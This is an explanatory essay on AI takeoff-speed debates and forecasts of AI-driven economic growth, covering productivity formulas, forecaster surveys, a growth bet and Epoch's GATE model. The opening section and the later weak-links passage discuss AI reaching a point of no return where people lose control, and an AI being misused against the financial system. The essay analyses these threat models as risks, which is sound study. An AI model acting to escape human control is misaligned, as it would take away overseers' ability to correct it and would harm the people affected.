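Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. For many conquered peoples, something like a point of no return came long before growth accelerated. It could also come quickly, as in Mexico, which Hernán Cortés conquered in two years.

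Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. He relied on population estimates for individual countries, which he considered more reliable than figures for the whole world.

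| Annual population growth | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% |

He compared this to US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with clearly strange events beginning during the second doubling, a scenario that would not have surprised him. Kokotajlo replied that, on his figures for world output, an observer could not have recognized a faster trend until 1700, when the conquests were already far advanced. But he accepted that the precedent supported his view less than he had thought.

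The British figures support Christiano's view, but Spain's population growth hardly changed after it conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, which supports Kokotajlo's. Population is only a rough guide to output, however, and Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy. He was not sure what in that history would correspond to people losing control of AI.

### What Kokotajlo would measure instead

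Kokotajlo proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before the first potential point of no return:

- Smaller AI failures happen before catastrophic ones, so people can learn from them. He called these warning shots.
- The important AI systems are diverse, rather than all being copies of one model.
- Many more people are seriously worried about the risk.
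- Many projects are making progress, rather than a few.
- The world is already strange, with important things happening fast and new technologies upsetting earlier expectations.

He admitted that this definition is imprecise, but preferred it to a precise definition of something less important. In a 2026 post in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen called Christiano's threshold arbitrary and warned that people easily attach other assumptions to "slow takeoff", such as that the public will be alert to the danger or that AI will be easier to make safe. He would rather estimate the time between milestones such as the automation of coding, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo's definition avoids an arbitrary number, but it makes public alertness part of what "slow" means. With Larsen's milestones, someone can predict several years of visible progress without also predicting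 that people will respond to it.

Kokotajlo's essay also considers the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some acceleration should come first. He replies that speeding up world growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that by then it might already have automated enough to cause a point of no return. In the comments, he says that by faster growth he means roughly 9% a year or more, so AI could add a percentage point or two to growth earlier without contradicting him. He also agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better gauge than world output.

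Christiano objected most directly to the point about lags. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so that companies could put a system to work in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind.

Late in 2021 he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70% on an intuitive definition and about 85% on Christiano's. Around the start of 2025, after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, he wrote that fast takeoff by Christiano's definition looked more and more likely because progress was making timelines shorter. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems have little time to double world output, even if there is no hidden threshold and regulators are not obstructive.

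### Whether ordinary growth counts in its favour

Yudkowsky was claiming credit for past events long before the 2021 exchange. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to take decades or centuries, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone against Hanson even more than he had expected. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had predicted those years badly. He said that if their views made the same predictions until the end of the world, Yudkowsky should not claim credit for his in the meantime.

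In 2023 Christiano suggested a rough way of scoring the fast-takeoff view on AI revenue. He supposed that, under this view, annual revenue from general AI systems could reach anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion before explosive growth, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Once revenue passes $1 billion, two of the six ranges are ruled out, and the odds shift by a factor of 3/2 toward a rival view under which revenue was certain to get that far. At $100 billion, four are ruled out and the factor is 3.

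Steven Byrnes, who also thought a fast takeoff likely, rejected the method. His prediction concerned a kind of AI that did not yet exist, and he thought it implied nothing about the revenue of language models. Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must believe that weaker systems won't transform the world first, and so must expect some limit on their impact. The only realistic exception he saw was for people who expect the decisive systems to arrive so soon that weaker ones have no time to become important. Kokotajlo later took a position close to this.

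Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question with a deadline on which they disagreed. Later in 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano had said that losing on this question might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the forecast, but it was about how abruptly the technology would improve, and Christiano had thought a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

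Ordinary growth can also be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he expected it with more confidence than Christiano did. In 2021 it provided almost no evidence, since AI was still too weak for either of them to expect a visible effect on world output. Ordinary growth would be stronger evidence once AI can do much of the work of skilled professionals. But economists who expect modest growth predicted the same thing. Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in the three views and thinks that ordinary growth alongside such capable AI had a 90% chance on the fast-takeoff view, 90% on the modest-growth view and 40% on the slow-takeoff view. After observing it, they should put 18% on slow takeoff and 41% on each of the others.

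## The modest-growth case: AI spreads like earlier technologies

Economists who hold the modest-growth view expect ordinary growth to continue for much longer than Yudkowsky does. They compare AI to electricity and computers, which changed most kinds of work and added about a percentage point to annual productivity growth while they spread. If AI follows the same course, neither a slow nor a fast takeoff is near.

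*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 points to annual growth. The other two, at 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI eventually automates almost all work. The figures are only roughly comparable, because some refer to total factor productivity and others to labour productivity or GDP. If AI added 2.8 points to the world economy's 2025 growth rate of 3.5%, output would still take about eleven years to double.

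Economists can expect rapid progress in AI and still forecast modest growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish and think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, about twice the recent US rate.

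### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known low estimate, which first appeared in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small saving on one task raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to that task's share of GDP. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and AI makes it 20% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 0.2%. Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives

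gain in total factor productivity = *E* × *P* × *S* × *L*

where *E* is the share of GDP from tasks that AI could help with, *P* is the share of those tasks that firms will find worth automating within ten years, *S* is the average saving in labour costs, and *L* is labour's share of the value added in those tasks. The last term is there because AI saves labour, and wages are only part of the cost. A 27% saving on labour reduces the total cost of a task by about 15% if labour accounts for 57% of it.

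Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got an answer ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks (*E*) | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating (*P*) | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs (*S*) | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
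| Labour share (*L*) | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | About 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the formula multiplies the differences together. The exposed share matters most. If Acemoglu had set it at 60% and kept his other inputs, his estimate would have been 2% over ten years.

The two exposure figures were measured differently. The 20% figure comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study based on the abilities each job requires, which found that 60% of US work is exposed to AI. They also assumed that exposed tasks make up about the same share of GDP as of all tasks. The largest part of the gap therefore has little to do with how fast AI will improve.

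Aghion and Bunel also ran their calculation with the lowest and highest published values for each input, and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They checked these against earlier technologies. European labour productivity grew 1.3 points a year faster during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War, and US productivity grew 0.8 points a year faster during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. In both cases the gains came long after the invention, and growth later slowed.

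This formula cannot produce a four-year doubling, whatever percentages are put into it. If AI could help with every task, every firm found it worth using, and labour costs fell to nothing, the first three inputs would all be 100%. With a labour share of 57%, total factor productivity would then rise 57% in ten years, or about 4.6% a year. Extra investment would add to that, but a four-year doubling needs annual growth about 15 percentage points above the current world rate. The formula has this limit because it is an approximation for small changes, so a low result is not evidence that explosive growth is impossible.

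### Inputs that AI progress has overtaken

Of the figures in Acemoglu's estimate, the 23% share of tasks worth automating has held up worst. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that US firms would profit from automating 23% of the vision tasks AI could do, given costs at the time. Aghion and Bunel objected that using this figure for a ten-year forecast assumes AI will get no cheaper, and that language models may differ from computer vision. The study projected that the share would reach about 50% within ten years if costs fell 22% a year, and about 80% if they halved every year.

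The 27% saving is also out of date. It averages a 40% productivity gain in a study of professionals using ChatGPT with a 14% gain among customer-service workers in their first month with an AI assistant. The customer-service gain later settled at about 25%, and using that figure would raise the average to about 33%. Both studies tested tools that helped people do tasks. AI systems now carry out many tasks from start to finish, and the saving on those could be much larger.

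The exposed share has probably risen for the same reason, since the 20% estimate is based on what language models could do in 2023. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September 2026 that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months (reported in Zhao 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). He estimated that current models, used as people already use them, could raise labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if the gains spread through the economy over a decade.

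McCrory also co-wrote a 2026 study with the economist Anton Korinek and three others, which sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030. The MIT Stone Center converts their results to annual gains in total factor productivity of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points. In the modest scenario, the lowest of the three, AI affects 20% of tasks and spreads to 20% of their uses, which is close to the inputs behind Acemoglu's central estimate in 2024.

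Acemoglu's assumptions about adoption have held up better as AI has progressed. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI. Acemoglu also distinguished easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. Because the early studies covered easy tasks, he thought the ten-year gain would probably be below 0.53%. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuum along which AI will keep advancing. If he is right, AI will eventually do the hard tasks too, and the formula's inputs will keep rising.

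The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the paper's biggest problem, and argues that even a moderate shift towards research that uses a lot of computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel acknowledged the same gap in their own estimate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain that an invention like the light bulb raises growth only until everyone has one, whereas a technology that improves innovation itself can raise it for much longer. They leave open which kind AI will be.

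### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for this made little difference.

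The respondents considered three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

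AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast average annual growth in US GDP, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Median forecast of US growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
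|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

US growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. Even at the highest growth rate in the table, forecast by AI experts assuming rapid progress, output would take about 13 years to double. The economists were much less sure about growth under rapid progress than about growth overall. Their typical 80% range for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%, and 7% growth would still be far too slow to double output in four years.

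Karger and colleagues found that, among the economists, differences over what a given level of AI would do to growth accounted for 16% of the variation in forecasts for 2025–29, compared with 0.3% for differences over which level would arrive. Most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. This conflicts with Cunningham's argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress, but the comparison is imperfect because two people could both choose "rapid" and imagine very different machines. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the reason.

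### Why very capable AI might not mean fast growth

The economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they also reasoned that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that energy and chips may run short. An ageing population and lower immigration mean fewer workers, and trade wars or political instability could cancel some of the gains. Several economists also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

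In the rapid scenario, the forecasters expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050, and they attributed more than half of that fall to AI. The fall reduces the number of workers by about half a percent a year, so their median forecasts for 2045–49 are 4% growth in labour productivity but only 3.5% growth in GDP. On their account, AI raises output per hour but partly offsets that gain by reducing the hours people work.

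The main objection to these forecasts is that they underestimate growth in the rapid scenario. Delays in construction and adoption explain why growth might reach only 3.3% before 2030, when the new abilities would barely have arrived. Those delays are a less convincing explanation for the 2045–49 forecast, at least fifteen years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks at no greater cost. By then, robots could build power plants and AI managers could reorganize firms. Using the economists' median forecasts, the researchers project that the US economy would be only 25% larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in the overall forecast, which seems a small gain from machines that can do most human work.

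Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. In a separate panel in February 2026, people gave the rapid scenario higher odds but made much the same economic forecasts. However, the survey asked about only two five-year periods, so respondents who expected a burst of growth in the 2030s, followed by a return to normal, could not record it. The projection fills in the years between the two periods with a straight line.

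Supporters of explosive growth point out that people before the Industrial Revolution had no precedent for what followed either. In Britain, growth in output per person rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07% a year before 1652 to 1.02% by 1850. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, considers the comparison misleading. Growth in early modern Britain was so erratic that single years at ten times the long-run average were fairly common, whereas now they are rare. An acceleration of similar size relative to the usual year-to-year variation would bring growth in leading economies today to about 2.8%. This weakens the case for expecting another tenfold rise, but it doesn't make Clancy's 2.8% an upper limit, because how much growth fluctuates from year to year doesn't determine how far its average can move.

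In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept more of the technologists' premises. They write that AI is transformative and that they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

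Yudkowsky cited drug approval as an obstacle in much the same way, but Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether drug testing itself can become faster. They want reforms that would speed it up, so their position doesn't imply that growth must stay low. That position is hard to test against GDP because they give no growth forecast.

They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. This resembles Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks, which has held up better than his numbers. Two of the three set out an earlier version of their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. By "normal" they meant something like electricity or the internet, so they were not predicting small effects.

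### The bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on whether, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will have risen by at least 15% within a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms.

| Bettor for fast growth | Stake | Bettor against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
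| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bettors will use figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and adjust the stakes for inflation. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the losers honouring the bet. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

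The bet's 15% threshold is lower than the 18.9% annual growth needed to double output in four years, and the economy has to reach it only once. Four consecutive years at 15% would raise output by 75%. The bet also covers only the United States. If the country produces a quarter of world output and grows 15% while the rest of the world grows 3%, world output grows 6%. The fast-growth side could therefore win without world output doubling in four years, or lose in 2033 and see such a doubling begin the next year. Because a single year of 15% growth could begin either a slow or a fast takeoff, the bet tests the modest-growth view better than it distinguishes between the two kinds of takeoff.

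At four-to-one odds, a bet on fast growth makes money on average if the probability of fast growth is above 20%, and a bet against it makes money if the probability is below 20%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sees a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll. But the odds show only that the two sides' probability estimates fall on opposite sides of some threshold, which need not be exactly 20%. If a country grew 15% in a year, both sides would probably be richer, so money would matter less to them. If that made a dollar worth half as much to everyone, the threshold would rise to one in three. MacAskill and his allies would need to think fast growth more likely than that, while Moll and Ho could accept the bet at any lower probability. The chance that a loser won't pay, or the wish to draw attention to the question, could also shift the threshold.

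The odds also don't show how far anyone's estimate is from the 20% break-even point. Moll would take the same bet whether he thought the chance was 15% or one in a thousand. But in their essay, he and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. A year of 15% growth by 2033 would be a larger rise in less time, so he presumably puts its chance well below 20%.

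## Would very capable AI raise measured output?

The people betting on 15% growth may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how very capable AI would affect GDP. The second disagreement also matters for takeoff, because people can treat a four-year doubling of output as a warning of more powerful systems only if useful AI raises output and statisticians can measure the increase.

### How automation could make growth explosive

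In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers brings limited gains. In a standard model where labour earns 60% of income, doubling the machines raises output by only 32%, because the same number of people have to run them all. Doubling both machines and workers would double output, but no country can double its workforce in a few years.

If machines could do all the work that people do, a country could turn part of its output into additional workers. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives a simple version with robots that can make everything, including more robots. Suppose there are *K* robots and each produces the equivalent of *A* new robots a year, so that total output is *AK*. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output in new robots, and a share *d* of the existing ones wear out each year, then the number of robots and total output both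 grow at the rate

*g* = *sA* − *d*

For example, if each robot produces output worth one new robot a year, 25% of output is invested, and 5% of robots wear out each year, output grows 20% a year and doubles in just under four years, without any improvement in technology. If better designs let each robot produce output worth two robots a year, growth rises to 45%.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, separates two effects of AI. AI can let capital "self-replicate", which usually speeds up growth, and "self-improve" by doing research, which speeds up growth further. Trammell thinks the upper limit on growth is extremely high, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

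### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

The robot economy grows this fast because machines can do everything in it. Suppose instead that every product needs an hour of design and an hour of assembly, and that AI cuts design time by a factor of 100 but leaves assembly unchanged. A product now takes 1.01 hours of work instead of two, so the same workforce can make about twice as many if the designers can retrain as assemblers, but no more than before if they can't.

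Sometimes more of one task can partly make up for less of another, as when a better design is easier to assemble. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the tasks must be done in fixed proportions and higher when one can more easily replace the other. A common formula for output is

*Y* = (½*x*₁^*ρ* + ½*x*₂^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of the two tasks and *ρ* equals 1 − 1/elasticity. The table shows how much output rises when the first task becomes 100 times cheaper.

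| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers cannot change tasks | Output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.61 | 2.7 times | 4.0 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |

Eliminating the labor needed for design would add little to output. At an elasticity of 0.61, output would stay below six times its original level, even if workers could move freely between design and assembly. Any growth beyond that would have to come from better assembly or more assemblers.

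Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes two of Jones's examples. Software is only about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would have a limited effect. In the more ambitious example, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%.

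The two-task formula also gives a 19% rise in output if the first task becomes free, workers cannot change tasks and the elasticity is 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.61, output would nearly triple. Economists have little evidence on which elasticity applies to AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it measures how well capital in general substitutes for labour.

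The speed of automation matters as much as the strength of the bottleneck, because bottlenecks limit how far output can rise but not how quickly it gets there. Even with fixed proportions, the designers and assemblers eventually double their output. A four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year, while a doubling over thirty years would mean only 2.3%.

Jones and Tonetti estimated from US history that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs, so the economy gains mainly by handing more tasks to machines. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, total factor productivity in the private sector would have grown 87% less by 2023. In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if the historical pattern continues. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did,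 growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

These numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will happen much earlier than Jones assumes, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks because solving those would be most profitable. Companies had the same incentive in the past and growth stayed slow, but they did not have AI to do the research.

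Weak links may also make AI dangerous sooner. Jones notes that damaging a single link can cause great harm, so someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system. Such an AI might add little to GDP, which supports Kokotajlo's argument that dangerous abilities can take effect before growth rises.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

The research organization Epoch AI built a model that combines self-replicating capital with bottlenecks. Its paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts:

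- The first part turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- The second works out which tasks AI can do with that compute, and how many "digital workers" are available for each. Their number is the computing power assigned to a task divided by the amount needed to match one person.
- The third combines digital and human workers with other inputs to produce output, some of which goes back into AI.

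World output in the model is

*Y* = *A* × *T*^(1−*α*−*μ*) × *K*^*α* × *F*^*μ*

where *A* is the level of technology outside AI, which stays constant, *T* is the total amount of work done, *K* is physical capital such as buildings and machinery, and *F* is anything in fixed supply, such as land. The exponents set how much each input matters. The model calculates *T* much as in the two-task example, but with a continuous range of tasks and a default elasticity of 0.61.

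Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at about 50–70%. Growth of 20% a year is enough to double output in four years, so the default model reaches that pace while people still do most tasks. Workers move from automated tasks to the rest, which weakens the bottleneck created by tasks AI can't do. If 30% of tasks became free and everyone in them moved, the total amount of work done would rise about 2.5-fold.

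Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers do not capture much of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. With these assumptions, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, too slow for output to double in four years. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

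Some of the default model's predictions are plainly wrong. The optimal investment in AI in the model is $25 trillion in 2025, about 24% of world output, and two of the brakes reduce this only to about 15%. The model also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They could not fully explain the gap between optimal and actual investment, but took it as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. It could equally be evidence that the model leaves out obstacles that investors can see.

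Several assumptions push the model's results up. It assumes that a single planner invests for everyone's benefit, that data never run short, and that no law reserves a job for people. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* adds that the model also assumes AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, when in practice many tasks would need robots. But the model leaves out the effect of AI speeding up research in fields such as medicine or materials, which would raise growth further.

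Epoch AI says GATE's predictions are not Epoch's own forecasts, and Potlogea and Ho recommend the model for qualitative insight rather than precise numbers. They conclude that nobody should be confident either that explosive growth will come or that it is impossible. GATE is good evidence that moderate bottlenecks don't rule out a four-year doubling if automation is fast. But the speed of automation in the model depends largely on how much computing power people assume each task needs, so GATE is weak evidence that automation will be fast.

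### How GDP weighs goods that become cheap

GATE predicts a single quantity called output, but statisticians have to combine millions of different goods. They weight the growth in each good's quantity by its share of spending:

*g* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + …

where *w*₁ is the first good's share of spending and *g*₁ is the growth in its quantity. If people spend 5% of their money on a service and its quantity grows 20% in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth. Suppose its price then falls so far that it takes only 1% of spending. Another 20% increase adds just 0.2 points.

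Computers have followed this pattern. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that an ordinary desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that period, average US income kept growing at about 2% a year.

The shrinking weight makes sense because buyers value the millionth unit of something less than the first. Trammell imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. Measured at the old price of juice, GDP would rise enormously, but people would just have more juice than they could drink. If AI produces a thousand times as much text and readers want only slightly more of it, a small rise in GDP reasonably measures their gain.

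Measured output misses some of the value of new goods. A price index compares this year's price with last year's, and a new product has no earlier price, so statisticians can include it only after people have started using it. By then they have missed the gain from its becoming available. If the product is free, there is no spending to weight it by, and GDP may never record its value to people who use it at home. But when a company uses a free chatbot to make more products, GDP counts those products.

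### What users would want in return for giving up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the missing value for US users by asking each person whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted each amount to estimate the average payment people would need. Since anyone who gives up a paid subscription also stops paying for it, this average measures the value of AI beyond its price, which economists call consumer surplus.

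In March 2026, the average value among 1,908 users was $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

Half of the users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers valued a month of AI at no more than $500 for any user, so they may have underestimated the total. If everyone in that 12% had required $2,000, the average would have been about $305 and the yearly total about $420 billion.

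Other problems could make the estimate too high. The question was hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology. Nearly half of the respondents also used AI for work, so some of the value they reported may already appear in GDP as their employers' output.

Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts an earlier $97 billion estimate of users' gains at 0.33% of US GDP, which was about $29.3 trillion in 2024. The July 2026 estimate is about 0.6% on the same basis. The effect on growth depends on the yearly change in these gains, which was $67 billion, so counting them in full would have raised US growth over that year by roughly 0.2 percentage points.

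### Could growth stay slow after full automation?

Trammell argues that GDP has a deeper problem, which perfect surveys of new goods would not solve. Suppose an economy produces only food, and its output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. As people get enough to eat, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though they are better off than if they had only food.

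AI could have the same effect on a far larger scale. Once machines can do all human work, they might invent many new goods, and people might spend most of their money on those that are still hard to make. In one of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but growth never speeds up because people have moved on to newer goods by then. Full automation therefore has an ambiguous effect on measured growth, even if it greatly improves people's lives.

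The best reply is that the same machines would also bring new goods sooner. If robots did everything 100 times as fast as people, the inventions and products of the next thousand years could arrive in ten. People could shift their spending just as they would have anyway, and growth would still be about 100 times faster. Trammell finds this argument powerful but not conclusive, because some research has to happen in sequence and AI may change which goods people invent as well as how soon.

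Trammell shows that measured growth could be slow after full automation, but he doesn't think this is the most likely result. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land, natural resources or the human touch, permanently limits growth to no more than ten times today's rate. Allowing for other possibilities too, he thinks growth is as likely as not to peak above that level, which is roughly the threshold for explosive growth.

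### Sectors where rules matter more than technology

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that technology is not the main obstacle to growth in the largest sectors of the economy. Land-use rules drive the cost of housing in big cities. Energy projects face years of permits and lawsuits. In transport, the United States has banned supersonic flight over land for fifty years, and the government had opposed even smaller crews on cargo trains. In medicine, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction within the industry.

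Dourado expected AI to transform media, where few rules limit its use, but media make up only about 2% of world GDP. He compared AI to the internet, which changed how he worked without ending decades of weak productivity growth. Yudkowsky also expects regulation to hold output down, but Dourado's argument doesn't depend on a later AI that escapes regulation.

These sectors would act like the assembly task. Suppose they account for 40% of spending and grow 2% a year whatever AI can do. Total output would have to grow 18.9% a year to double in four years, so everything else would have to grow about 30% a year. It would have to grow even faster as its prices fell and people spent a larger share of their money on housing and health. Growth that fast is hard to imagine under current rules, but Dourado's examples are mostly American, and Christiano thought it unlikely that every government would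 block it.

*Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a review of Dourado's essay, concludes, much as Yudkowsky did, that AI may change the economy little until it is capable of taking over the world. That makes Christiano's view less likely, but the obstacles Dourado describes prevent real production rather than its measurement, so they can explain low growth even if GDP is accurate.

### How much could measurement hide?

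In the year to July 2026, the unmeasured gain to US users was worth about 0.2 percentage points of growth. Even if the surveys had captured only a quarter of the gain, the full amount would have been worth less than one point. Earlier technologies also produced unmeasured gains. Collis, one of the researchers behind the surveys, estimated that between 2004 and 2017 better smartphones added 0.63 points a year to US growth, and Facebook 0.05 to 0.11 points, on a measure that includes such benefits. AI speeds up growth on that kind of measure only if its unmeasured gains are larger than the ones they replace.

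The statistics therefore plausibly miss a few tenths of a point now, and at most about one. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year, so ordinary GDP figures can't show whether AI's effect is negligible or modest. Better health could increase the amount missed later. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give people decades of additional healthy life, and GDP would record little of what that is worth to them.

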